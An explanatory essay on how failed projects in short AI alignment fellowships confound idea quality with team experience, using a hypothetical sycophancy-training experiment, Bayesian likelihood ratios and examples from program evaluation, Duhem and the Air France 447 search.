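# Confounding of Idea Quality with Researcher Experience in Failed Short Alignment Projects

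## Short alignment programs and what a failed project is

AI alignment is the field of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Many people enter it through programs of about three months, in which a newcomer does a research project under a more experienced mentor. Some of these projects are the first test of an idea, and some of them fail. The idea may have been bad, or the test may have been weak, and people who hear of the failure later may have little evidence to tell which.

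Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to even when that person is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In a hypothetical project, a mentor suspects that models learn this partly from tone. People who sound sure in the training text are usually right, so a model comes to treat a confident tone as evidence. The mentor proposes an untested fix called tone balancing, which is extra training on a few thousand conversations where confident speakers are wrong exactly as often as hesitant ones and the model's replies follow the facts. A fellow one year out of a mathematics degree takes it on in a ten-week program, writes the conversations, trains a small open model on them, and measures how often the model endorses a user's false statement. The rate is 62% before the training and 61% after. The write-up reports no effect, the fellow takes a job elsewhere, and the mentor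 goes back to other work. What does this result show about tone balancing?

That depends on what happened during the ten weeks, and it helps to know what ten weeks in such a program contain.

### The programs

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time program based in Berkeley and London. Its autumn 2026 round ran for ten weeks and ended on December 4; other rounds run to twelve. MATS planned its summer 2026 round, its largest so far, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. For the round that starts on January 19, 2027, the listed benefits include a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of compute (processor time for training and running models), and free housing and food. Ten weeks is also a common length elsewhere. For example, the winter fellowship at Cambridge ERA:AI runs from January 18 to March 26, 2027.

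The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and remote. Its spring 2026 round, from February 16 to May 16, offered more than 130 projects. Kairos, the organization that runs the program, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in fall 2025, or just under four mentees per project. SPAR says a project can apply for up to $30,000 for compute and other research expenses.

AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, also part-time and online, had 27 public projects between January 12 and April 19, 2026. It runs on much less money, and had no funds for stipends when it was recruiting project leads.

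The published lengths and weekly hours give a rough figure for the work one person puts in:

| Program | Length | Hours per week | Hours per person | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | 40 | 400–480 | at least 1 hour a week with the mentor |
| SPAR | 13 weeks | 5–20 | 65–260 | mentor spends 2–10 hours a week on the team |
| AI Safety Camp | 14 weeks | 10 | 140 | project lead works at least 10 hours a week |

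A SPAR participant at the low end of the range spends less than two full working weeks on a project, and an AI Safety Camp participant spends three and a half. A team of four spends between 260 and 1,040 hours in total on a SPAR project, but part of that goes to coordination among people who may never meet.

Fellows spend only part of their time on the experiment. In one large MATS stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda), they spend about a week trying out projects before choosing one. In a ten-week round, that leaves nine weeks, or 360 hours, to learn the tools, build the experiment, run it and write it up. The minimum of one hour a week with a mentor comes to ten hours over the round. Many fellows get more guidance than that, through chat messages, weekly meetings with a research manager or a mentor who is generous with their time. At the Alignment Research Center, a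 small theoretical research group that hosts MATS fellows, two to three hours a week with the mentor is not unusual.

Some projects also continue after the program ends. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. At 40 hours a week, an extension would add roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours, between two and five times the hours spent on the original project.

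### Who picks the idea

Somebody other than the newcomer who will test an idea usually helps select it. MATS described its selection for winter 2024–25 as a "chain of trust", in which staff select advisors, advisors help select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select the specific project. That winter 87 people applied to be mentors, and twelve advisors rated them out of ten. The program generally accepted everyone who averaged seven or more, then added some who averaged between five and seven to widen the range of research. For certain neglected areas it paid special attention to the advisors who specialize in them, so a mentor in one of those areas could be accepted with a middling average.

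Who chooses the project differs from one stream to the next. In the autumn 2026 round of MATS, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and left tactics to the fellow. At the Alignment Research Center, mentor and fellow chose a project together. In the stream led by the AI company Anthropic, researchers pitched projects at the start and became the main mentors for those they had pitched, though fellows could also pitch their own. One biosecurity mentor let fellows scope their own work, subject to agreement.

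The part-time programs are simpler. A SPAR mentor proposes a project scoped to three months, and mentees apply to join it. At AI Safety Camp, the project lead brings an idea, which need not be original, and the organizers help turn it into a plan. AI Safety Camp intends to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously for its next edition. If this works, it should weed out some bad ideas before projects begin.

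Mentors in these programs can be less senior than the title suggests. SPAR typically looks for the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, and AI Safety Camp requires only one year of a PhD, or one earlier program, to lead a research project. So someone who was a beginner last year may be supervising beginners this year, on an idea that none of them has enough practice to test well.

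Mentors most likely give untried ideas to beginners because they have more ideas than time. The program offers them extra help, and an older SPAR recruiting page, *For Mentors*, appeals to the "plenty of ideas and research directions that have yet to be fully explored". Spending a year on an untried idea is also risky for a senior researcher, while a student who spends a spring on one loses fairly little if it fails. AI Safety Camp uses this as a selling point, presenting itself to funders as an incubator for unconventional approaches. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted projects from the public lists of four fellowships by research theme and described such projects as "more like a bet than a menu".

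It would be useful to know how often a newcomer's project really is the first test of its idea. There seems to be no count, only examples. The spring 2026 list from SPAR, which runs to 137 projects, has several good candidates:

- David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute proposed attention consistency training. Earlier work had tried to make models less sycophantic and harder to manipulate by training them to keep their outputs, or their internal activations, consistent. This project would enforce consistency on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words against each other.
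- Paul Rapoport proposed a learning agent built on infra-Bayesian theory, which lets an agent reason with sets of probability distributions where it cannot settle on one. The goal was a proof of concept on problems where the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice.
- Dmitry Manning-Coe offered temporal crosscoders, a new design for a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable parts.

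Other projects on the same list are not first tests. One continues a mentor's earlier SPAR project on automatic explanations of model internals, and two examine inoculation prompting, a training technique that Anthropic already uses in production. Many more do not test an idea in this sense. For example, a one-page brief on AI security for French officials can be late or badly written, but it cannot fail to find an effect because it does not look for one.

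The examples are limited evidence because mentors wrote these descriptions to attract applicants, before any work began. A method that looks new in such a list may have already failed in unpublished work, and the team may have ended up testing something else. AI Safety Camp published similar summaries for its 11th edition, in which one lead called a class of risk "under-studied" and another promised to take monitoring tools into "under-explored settings". Those phrases describe neglected directions but don't show whether anyone had already tested the particular idea.

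### Direction, idea and experience

A failure counts very differently against a direction than against an idea. A *direction* is a line of research, such as reducing sycophancy by changing the training data, that contains many possible ideas and experiments. An *idea* is a specific claim or method within a direction, such as tone balancing, that an experiment can test. If tone balancing is worthless, there are still dozens of other ways to change the training data. A *probe* is a short first test of an idea that uses few resources, like the fellow's ten-week project.

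*Idea quality* is how well an idea would do if a team carried it out competently with adequate resources. It can't be observed directly, and it doesn't depend on who tests the idea. *Execution quality* is how well a given team carried out the test, regardless of the idea's merit. A meticulous test of a hopeless idea has high execution quality but still produces no positive result.

The last term is *experience*, which here means only a team's prior research practice. Experienced teams often also have more time, compute and mentoring, and it is easy to mistake the effects of those resources for the effects of experience. In these programs, experience and resources do not always go together. Many SPAR mentees have no research experience, but a veteran with only 65 hours and a small budget might also fail to get tone balancing to train properly. A MATS fellow can be a beginner with $24,000 of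 compute and a mentor at a leading laboratory. Someone new to alignment may still be an experienced researcher. MATS requires no prior experience in AI safety, so a fellow without any could be a physicist with ten published papers.

### Four outcomes that all get called failure

People say a project failed when any of four rather different things has happened.

The test may have worked and found no effect, which is the only one of the four outcomes that gives much evidence about the idea. In the invented case, this would mean that the trained model no longer relied on a confident tone in fresh conversations, and that the measure of sycophancy could detect a change of useful size. If sycophancy still didn't change, the mentor's guess about the cause looks wrong, at least for that model and that amount of training.

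The test may also never have worked. For example, a mistake in the code could make the model train on predicting the user's lines instead of its own replies. The training would run to the end and the error would fall as expected, but the model would learn nothing about how to answer a confident user. The result could still be 62% before and 61% after. If the fellow never noticed the mistake, the write-up would be identical to one from a sound test with the same result.

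A project can also run out of time. Say the conversations take seven weeks to write, the first training run crashes in week nine, and the fellow needs week ten to prepare a talk. The deadline is real because MATS fellows present their work at a symposium at the end of the program, and SPAR teams present theirs at a Demo Day. An extension could give the fellow time to finish. But MATS intends its extensions for fellows who showed strong research potential in the main phase, and someone with no result by week ten may struggle to show that, or may not apply. If so, the projects that most need extra time are less likely to get it. AI Safety Camp teams can continue on their own time for as long as they like.

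Finally, the project may change subject. In week four the fellow discovers that the usual measure of sycophancy varies widely with small changes in wording, drops tone balancing, and writes a good paper about measurement instead. Mentors often want this flexibility. One biosecurity stream at MATS asked for fellows who are "happy to pivot in response to findings", and most fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on more than one project. The change is a success for the fellow, but tone balancing is as untested as before, and somebody who later asks about it will hear that a fellow once tried it and nothing came of it.

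Nobody appears to have counted how often each of the four occurs, and the figures that programs publish help little. MATS reports more than 215 research publications in four years and says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. SPAR says that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints. AI Safety Camp sums up its 10th edition by its papers, community resources, follow-up grants and career moves. It is sensible for a training program to track these outcomes, but a project can produce a paper after abandoning its original idea in the fourth week, and a fellow can get a good job after running a test that never worked.

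## Why one failed project cannot separate the idea from the team

The fellow's result on tone balancing, 62% before the training and 61% after, has several causes, so nobody can infer the quality of the idea from it. Writing the result as a sum is the simplest way to see why.

### Idea, team, fit and chance

Score each project by how many percentage points it takes off the rate at which the model endorses false statements. The fellow's score is 1. For an idea *i* and a team *t*:

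score(*i*, *t*) = average + idea(*i*) + team(*t*) + fit(*i*, *t*) + chance

The average is what a typical project in the direction achieves. The idea term is how much better or worse the idea is than a typical idea, and the team term is how much better or worse the team is than a typical team. Fit is how unusually well or badly a team does with a particular idea. For example, a fellow with a mathematics degree may be better at infra-Bayesian theory than at writing thousands of realistic conversations. Chance is whatever would differ if the same team ran the same test again.

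Suppose the average is 6 points, so the fellow's score of 1 is 5 points below it, and ignore fit and chance. The 5-point gap could come entirely from the idea, tone balancing, or entirely from a team that would lose 5 points on any project. Tone balancing could even be 3 points better than a typical idea, if the team was 8 points worse than a typical team. Any amount added to the idea term can be subtracted from the team term without changing the score.

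Running more projects of the same kind doesn't separate the idea from the team. Forty ideas, each with its own team, give 40 scores and 80 unknowns, one for each idea and one for each team, even ignoring fit. Repeating the training with different random seeds is good practice, but it doesn't separate them either. Five hundred runs would average out chance and give a very precise figure for the combined effect of idea, team and fit, but the fellow still couldn't tell how much each contributed.

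### When success needs both a good idea and a working test

When a project either finds an effect or doesn't, idea quality and team skill combine more like multiplying than adding, because success needs both a good idea and a competent test. If the code fails to train the model at all, good and bad ideas both come out at zero. If the two factors simply added, a weak team would take the same amount off every idea, and a good idea would still beat a bad one tested by the same team.

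Two probabilities describe such a test. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a given team's test succeeds if the idea is good. The *false-success rate* is the probability that it appears to succeed if the idea is bad, perhaps through luck or a measurement error. Sensitivity depends on how often the team gets a test to work:

sensitivity = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

Here *w* is the probability that the test works, *d* is the probability that a working test detects a good idea, and *f* is the false-success rate, which for simplicity is the same whether or not the test works. As *w* falls to zero, sensitivity falls to *f*. If *f* is 0.05, good and bad ideas then both fail 95% of the time, so a failure is no evidence about the idea. When the test works some of the time, a failure is some evidence, and how far it should lower confidence depends on how often good ideas fail and how often bad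 ones do.

### Forty ideas

In a hypothetical example, a field assigns 20 mainstream ideas to experienced teams and 20 neglected ideas to newcomers. Four ideas in each group are good. Sensitivity is 0.7 for experienced teams and 0.25 for newcomers, and the false-success rate is 0.05 for both.

| | Mainstream ideas, experienced teams | Neglected ideas, newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that succeed | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
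| Bad ideas that appear to succeed | 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 | 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 |
| Expected successes | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Good ideas that fail | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The mainstream ideas succeed twice as often as the neglected ones, although the two groups are equally good. A funder who sees only the successes and assumes every test had a sensitivity of 0.7 would estimate that about 1.2 of the 20 neglected ideas are good, when four are.

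The expected counts also depend on newcomers and experienced teams having the same false-success rate, but the newcomers' rate may be higher. If it were 0.15, newcomers would have 3.4 expected successes, nearly as many as the experienced teams, and 2.4 of those would be false.

Several things can go wrong in a portfolio like this, and they need different remedies. One is noise from weak tests. In about 14% of such portfolios the newcomers would have no successes, and in about 22% they would do at least as well as the experienced teams. Testing more ideas reduces this noise, and with 2,000 ideas in each group, the experienced teams would have close to 360 successes and the newcomers close to 180.

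The odds would still be two to one because of *confounding*, the distortion of a comparison by a third factor, here the team, that varies with the thing being judged. Neglected ideas systematically go to newcomers, so comparing ideas also means comparing teams. A larger portfolio of projects only makes people more confident in the wrong answer, so the remedy is to change which teams test which ideas.

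Selection is different because it could make the neglected ideas themselves worse. Mentors may give newcomers the ideas they doubt and keep the promising ones. If those doubts are well founded, perhaps only two of the 20 neglected ideas are good, and the expected number of successes falls from 1.8 to 1.4. No one could reliably detect a difference that small in 20 projects. Selection could also make the neglected ideas better, if busy mentors give away ideas they like but have no time to test. There seems to be no data on which is more common. It would help if mentors recorded how promising they thought each idea was before giving it away, and assigning ideas to researchers at random would remove the problem.

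### Why statistical adjustment does not help

Adjusting for each team's experience works only if some experienced teams tested neglected ideas or some newcomers tested mainstream ones. Neither happened in the portfolio. In a regression, the column marking neglected ideas would be identical to the column marking newcomers, so their effects could not be separated. Matching would require an experienced team that tested a neglected idea, and the portfolio has none.

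Statisticians call the missing condition *positivity*, which here means that every kind of team has some chance of getting every kind of idea. Without it, according to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, observations will not support valid causal conclusions even if there is no confounding bias.

Why the combination is missing also matters. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, distinguishes combinations missing by chance from those missing by rule. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so a bigger registry of the same kind would not supply the treated patients needed for a comparison. If experienced alignment researchers took no neglected ideas this spring by chance, next year's projects may fill the gap.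 But even ten more years of records won't fill it if they avoid such ideas because spending a year on one is bad for a career.

Analysts can cope with gaps by reweighting the sample or restricting it to the region where the groups overlap, but *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that this changes the question to one about the overlapping region. These methods can't be used on the portfolio because it has no such region.

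The other option is to extrapolate. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, a study of kidney patients, used a method called G-estimation, which can fill empty cells this way if no confounder changes the size of the effect. Here the team does change it. Suppose newcomers also test 20 mainstream ideas, four of them good, and have the expected 1.8 successes. On the neglected ideas, of which only two are good this time, they have 1.4. An analyst subtracts the gap of 0.4 from the experienced teams' 3.6 successes and predicts that they would have had 3.2 with the neglected ideas. The right figure is 2.3. Newcomers' tests are too insensitive to show most of the difference between the two groups of ideas, and the extrapolation wrongly applies the small gap in their results to the experienced teams.

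### Crossing ideas with teams

The same 40 tests would be far more informative with a different assignment. Give each kind of team ten mainstream ideas and ten neglected ones, with two good ideas in every set of ten:

| Expected successes out of 10 | Mainstream ideas | Neglected ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced teams | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Newcomers | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Now the two kinds of idea do equally well within each kind of team, and experienced teams do twice as well as the others with either kind of idea. In a real portfolio these counts would be very noisy, but more data would help. The new assignment still wouldn't show whether tone balancing is a good idea, since only one team has tested it.

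To separate the idea from the team, researchers need a *crossed design*, a study in which several teams each test several of the same ideas. The smallest version has two teams and two ideas. Suppose team A scores 7 on the first idea and 4 on the second, and team B scores 3 and 0. The first idea scores 3 points higher with both teams. Whatever makes team B worse lowers both of its scores equally, so subtracting one from the other removes that effect. Similarly, comparing the teams on the same idea shows that team A scores 4 points higher on each.

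Real scores would not be so consistent. If the first idea were ahead by 3 points with team A and behind by 2 with team B, the reversal could be due to chance or to how well each idea suits each team, and the teams would have to repeat their tests to find out which. If the projects were recorded only as successes or failures, a very weak team B would add almost no information, because both ideas would usually fail with that team.

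Having two teams test each of 40 ideas takes 80 projects, and having three takes 120. Not every team has to test every idea, as long as shared ideas link the teams. If teams A and B have one idea in common, and B and C another, then A and C can be compared through B. But each link adds noise, and the comparison assumes that the fit between team and idea has only a small effect. A few machine-learning studies have tried something similar.

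### What comes along with experience

Even a crossed design would show only that experienced teams do better. The hours, compute and mentoring that often come with experience, or access to stronger models, could explain why their sensitivity is 0.7 rather than 0.25.

Too little time, compute, mentoring or access to large models could each plausibly have been the real cause of the tone-balancing project's failure. With another month, the fellow could have finished a crashed run. With more compute, the fellow could have tried 50,000 conversations as well as a few thousand. A mentor who read the code might have noticed in ten minutes that the model was training on the wrong lines. If only large models treat a confident tone as evidence, a team limited to a small open model would find nothing, however skilled it was.

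The next step depends on what held the project back. An extension solves a shortage of time, and a grant solves a shortage of compute. If the fellow lacked research practice, the idea needs a different team, or the same fellow some years later.

Giving the team more experience may not have a single effect, because it could mean several different changes. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality* describes a similar difficulty in kidney patients, who can raise their creatinine index by eating more protein, exercising or having inflammation treated, each of which may affect survival differently. The changes to a team also depend on each other. Extra compute is not much use to someone who doesn't know which runs to try, and a veteran who can reuse old code needs fewer hours.

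A cleaner comparison would give newcomers and veterans the same 360 hours, budget, supervision and models, so that those resources could not explain any remaining gap. The gap still might not come from practice. People who do well at research are more likely to stay in it, so some of the veterans' advantage may be talent they had at the start.

### Theory failure and implementation failure

People who evaluate social programs were writing about this problem in the 1960s. If a job-training scheme or a school reform changes nothing, the idea behind it may be wrong, or the staff may not have delivered the program properly. In a 1969 essay in *Readings in Evaluation Research*, Suchman asked evaluators to separate the "idea" of a program from the way staff carry it out. Suchman noted that most programs work through an intermediate process. *Program failure* means that the program did not change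 that process, and *theory failure* means that the process changed but the desired effect didn't follow. An obesity clinic meant to prevent heart disease, for example, could fail because its patients don't lose weight or because losing weight doesn't prevent heart disease.

Carol Weiss defined the two kinds of failure slightly differently when describing Suchman's earlier work in a 1997 chapter reprinted with Rogers (2007), *Theory-Based Evaluation*. In her wording, *implementation failure* means that the program did not put the intended activities into operation, and *theory failure* means that the activities did not bring about the desired effects.

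The two versions differ on a case that matters for alignment projects. Suppose the fellow's code was sound and the model trained properly on the balanced conversations, yet it still relied on a confident tone. Suchman would call this a program failure, because the intermediate process never changed, while Weiss would call it a theory failure. *The Essence of Program Theory* would also classify it as a theory failure. In its made-up scheme to hand out an apple a day, if people eat the apples but their vitamin C levels stay the same, the theory has failed at an early link.

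Weiss's version, in which the idea is the training method, is more useful for judging tone balancing. In this case, a sound test found that the method did not work. That result would not count against the mentor's suspicion that models learn sycophancy from tone, since nobody had yet managed to change how the model responds to tone.

The fellow's write-up gives only the rates before and after, so it is what Chen calls a black box evaluation in *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation*. A failure in such an evaluation could come from the theory or the implementation. Chen adds that the treatment may have been too weak or the measure not sensitive enough. A few thousand conversations could easily be too weak a treatment.

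*Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* recounts a study by Dobson and Cook of a program for ex-offenders, in which only one client in twenty received the program as described. The outcomes were therefore close to worthless as evidence about the program. Rossi (1978), in *Issues in the Evaluation of Human Services Delivery*, thought such problems were common in services that depend on personal contact, because the people who deliver the service often transform it. Research projects probably depend at least as much on the people who run them, since a fellow makes hundreds of small decisions that no project description covers.

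Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, argued that when a program fails to change the process it targeted, that failure is itself a reason to question the program's theory. Their argument has some merit, because an idea that no ordinary team can get to work may be a poor one for practical purposes, and an idea that fails whenever the details are slightly off is less valuable than a robust one.

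But one of their own examples shows the danger. A Florida county set up a program to coordinate services for patients leaving mental hospitals. There, 71.9% of patients received community services, compared with 91.7% in a similar county without the program, and 46.9% went back to hospital, compared with 38.5%. Chatterjee and colleagues took the result as support for theories that trace mental illness to social conditions, though they acknowledged that the policy might have been badly implemented. If patients in the program got less service than patients outside it, the study provides very little evidence about whether coordinated service works.

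### Duhem's argument

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had made a more general argument decades earlier. A physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on many assumptions about the instruments and the rest of physics. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem concluded that when the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

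One of Duhem's examples concerns measurement. Franz Neumann held that the vibration in polarized light is parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener derived from this that a pattern of light and dark bands should appear under certain conditions, looked for the bands, and didn't find them. That seemed to refute Neumann, but Wiener had assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis survives if the intensity depends on the potential energy instead.

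Tone balancing has five supporting assumptions of its own: the code trains the model on the right lines, the conversations are balanced, there are enough of them, the model is large enough to have the habit, and the measure can detect a change. If a good idea succeeds only when all five hold, and they are independent, a team that gets each one right 93% of the time has a sensitivity of about 0.7, while a team that gets each one right 76% of the time has a sensitivity of about 0.25. So the large gap in the 40-idea portfolio could come from fairly modest differences at each step.

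Duhem thought the problem was special to physics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that later philosophers have mostly extended it to every science. It also describes two cases in which astronomers blamed an assumption and kept the theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they guessed that an unknown planet was responsible, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they guessed at another planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the orbit. Blaming the team for a failed project likewise keeps the idea and faults an assumption, and it can also turn out to be right or wrong.

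It is also easy to abuse. In the Center for Justice Innovation's 2008 interview *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita*, Weiss said that practitioners who favor a program tend to explain away a bad evaluation by saying that the study was poor, the program hadn't run for long enough, or the staff weren't very skillful. Those who dislike the program champion the same findings. A mentor who is fond of tone balancing could make all these excuses even if the idea were worthless.

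Duhem left the decision to the "good sense" of scientists, which gives little guidance to a funder who has only a one-page write-up. He also compared physicists to a doctor, who has to guess at an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each piece. A small training experiment is more like the watch, because someone who has the code, the conversations and the trained model can check many of the parts one at a time.

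## How far a failure should lower confidence in an idea

Someone who hears only that a newcomer tested tone balancing and found nothing can still estimate how much confidence in the idea to lose. The estimate depends on their prior confidence, the team's sensitivity and its false-success rate. The values used here are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured them for alignment programs, though studies in other sciences and in machine learning suggest roughly how much teams differ.

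### The likelihood ratio of a failure

If 200 of 1,000 untested ideas are good, confidence in any one idea is 20%. Suppose newcomers test them all with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a false-success rate of 0.05. Then 150 of the good ideas and 760 of the 800 bad ones fail, so 16% of the 910 failed ideas are good. If experienced teams had tested the same ideas with a sensitivity of 0.7 and the same false-success rate, 820 would have failed, and 60 of those, or 7%, would be good.

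The general rule is easier to write with odds. A confidence of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the result is if the idea is good, divided by how probable it is if the idea is bad. A good idea fails with probability 1 − sensitivity and a bad one with probability 1 − false-success rate, so for a failure:

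likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-success rate)

Doctors use the same formula for a negative test result, as *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) explains. A ratio of 1 leaves confidence in the idea unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more the failure lowers that confidence.

| Who ran the failed test | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 20% |
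|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 0.25 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Unknown, either kind equally likely | 0.475 | 0.55 | 12% |
| Experienced team | 0.7 | 0.32 | 7% |

The middle row gives the right answer for a funder who knows that the test failed but not who ran it. That answer is no longer right once the funder learns that one fellow ran it in ten weeks.

The usual mistake is to apply the 7% from the bottom row to a newcomer's failure, which leaves the funder with less than half the confidence the evidence supports. Because likelihood ratios multiply, about five independent failures by newcomers would lower confidence as far as one failure by an experienced team.

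Even the experienced team's failure is only moderate evidence against the idea. Deeks and Altman count a ratio below 0.1 as strong grounds for ruling out a disease in most circumstances. With a false-success rate of 0.05, a team would need a sensitivity of just over 0.9 to get a ratio that low. The newcomers' ratio of 0.79 is close to one of Deeks and Altman's examples, in which a history of smoking less than the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years has a ratio of 0.73 for obstructive airway disease. A doctor who ruled out the disease on that basis would miss more than 70% of cases.

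Ignoring the failure completely is also a mistake. If finding an effect would make a hypothesis more probable, then not finding it has to make the hypothesis less probable, at least slightly. The philosopher Michael Strevens calls this the risk principle in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008). It rules out ignoring a failure on the grounds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, as people sometimes do. A mentor who would have counted a fall in sycophancy from 62% to 30% as support for an idea has to lose some confidence in the idea when sycophancy only falls to 61%.

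The 16% is an average over tests that worked and tests that didn't. Suppose a working test detects a good idea 80% of the time, and a broken one still appears to succeed 5% of the time. Newcomers' sensitivity of 0.25 then implies that about 27% of their tests work, since 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.05 is roughly 0.25. A funder who knew that the fellow's test had worked should lower their confidence to 5%, while one who knew it had been broken should stay at 20%. Strevens makes a similar exception for a fossil-hunting expedition whose truck breaks down on the way to the site, since the breakdown is no evidence about whether the fossils exist.

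Statistical power covers only part of this. *Replication of null results* explains that a study designed with 80% power will still miss an effect of the assumed size 20% of the time, and that a null result gets more ambiguous as power falls. But those figures hold only if the test works. The fellow could measure sycophancy on 10,000 conversations and have excellent power to detect a change, even though the code trained the model on the wrong lines.

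### Sharing the blame with the team

A failure should also lower the estimate of the team. Suppose a funder thinks the team is equally likely to be strong (sensitivity 0.7) or weak (0.25), and that this has no connection with the quality of the idea. There are four possibilities:

| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Good idea, strong team | 10% | 3.5% |
| Good idea, weak team | 10% | 8.7% |
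| Bad idea, strong team | 40% | 43.9% |
| Bad idea, weak team | 40% | 43.9% |

Confidence in the idea falls from 20% to 12%, but the probability that the team is weak rises only from 50% to 53%. The failure is weak evidence against the team because the funder already expected the idea to be bad, and bad ideas nearly always fail whoever tests them. If the funder had been 80% confident in the idea, the failure would have been more surprising. Confidence in the idea would have fallen to 69%, and the probability of a weak team would have risen to 65%.

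After the failure, the estimates of the idea and the team are linked. If the funder later learns that the team was weak, confidence in the idea should go back up from 12% to 16%, even without another experiment.

Analysts used this kind of reasoning in the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. After earlier searches had failed to find the wreck, French investigators asked the analysts for a map of where it was likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. The analysts multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This is the same update as for a failed project, with a false-success rate of zero.

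The analysts thought it unlikely that the surface search, as reported, would have found nothing for so long, so they assigned a probability of 0.7 that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. If the reported search had only a 10% chance of missing debris from some location, they would raise that figure to 73%. The 0.7 was a guess, but using it kept them from ruling out large areas of ocean because of a search that might not have worked.

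People who overrate a team will put too much of the blame for its failures on other things. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, model someone who overrates their own ability and whose results also depend on an outside factor. When results disappoint, this person blames the outside factor, adjusts their behavior accordingly, gets worse results and becomes even more pessimistic about that factor. A mentor who overrates the fellows in a stream could make the same mistake about a research direction. After the first failure, the mentor would think less of the direction and give the next project in it less attention, and that project would fail too.

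Underrating ability does less damage than overrating it in this model. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), which reports an experiment on the theory, explains that an underconfident person's error about the outside factor is limited by how wrong they are about their own ability. The model assumes that people never revise their view of their own ability, and the remedy for the mentor is to revise that view.

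AI systems that run experiments have a version of the same problem. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research agents that settle on a single explanation for a failed experiment and get stuck making small local changes. The system it proposes, SAGE, generates several explanations from the record of the failure and ranks them. SAGE first sends basic failures that produced no measurement to a separate repair step.

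### Several failures

If three newcomers test the same idea and all fail, the simplest approach is to multiply the three ratios. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives this rule for a series of diagnostic tests. The combined ratio here is 0.49, which lowers confidence in the idea from 20% to 11%. A funder who wrongly used the experienced team's ratio for each failure would end up below 1%.

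Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent given the quality of the idea, and newcomers' failures often aren't. The second and third fellows may reuse the first one's training code, including the mistake in it, or all three may use the same small model because the program's budget allows nothing larger.

Suppose there is an even chance that a shared fault made success impossible for all three teams, and that without the fault each team has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-success rate of 0.1. Any one team still has an overall sensitivity of 0.25 and a false-success rate of 0.05, so the first failure lowers confidence as much as before. But three failures lower it only to 14%, compared with 11% if they were independent. Further failures lower it very little, and eventually they start to raise it. After ten failures, confidence is back up to about 16%, compared with 2% if they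 were independent, because ten tests without even a false success are good evidence that something was wrong with all of them.

The search for flight 447 had a shared fault of this kind. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the plane's two underwater beacons. Stone and colleagues estimated that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving a crash, and that the ships had a 0.9 chance of hearing a working one within range. The ships would then detect at least one beacon with probability 0.92 if the beacons survived or broke independently, and 0.72 if they survived or broke together. Stone and colleagues settled on 0.77, giving more weight to the second case.

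Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of looking, in an area the ships had already covered thoroughly. Both beacons had probably failed, since the one recovered gave no signal even when investigators connected it to a charged battery. By the analysts' numbers, the chance that both were dead was 16% before the ships set out, and 70% given that the wreck was within range and the ships heard nothing. Listening again in the same area would not have helped. The analysts had doubts about the beacons and drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lies in a high-probability area of that map. They later wrote that estimating the beacon failure and the location jointly would have been better.

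Debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, is a possible example from alignment research. AI systems argue about an answer, and a weaker judge decides which one is right. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) found that human-written arguments for a right and a wrong answer about a long text did not help judges who hadn't read the whole text. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit. Five of the seven researchers and the type of task were the same, so it would be wrong to count these as two independent failures of debate in general.

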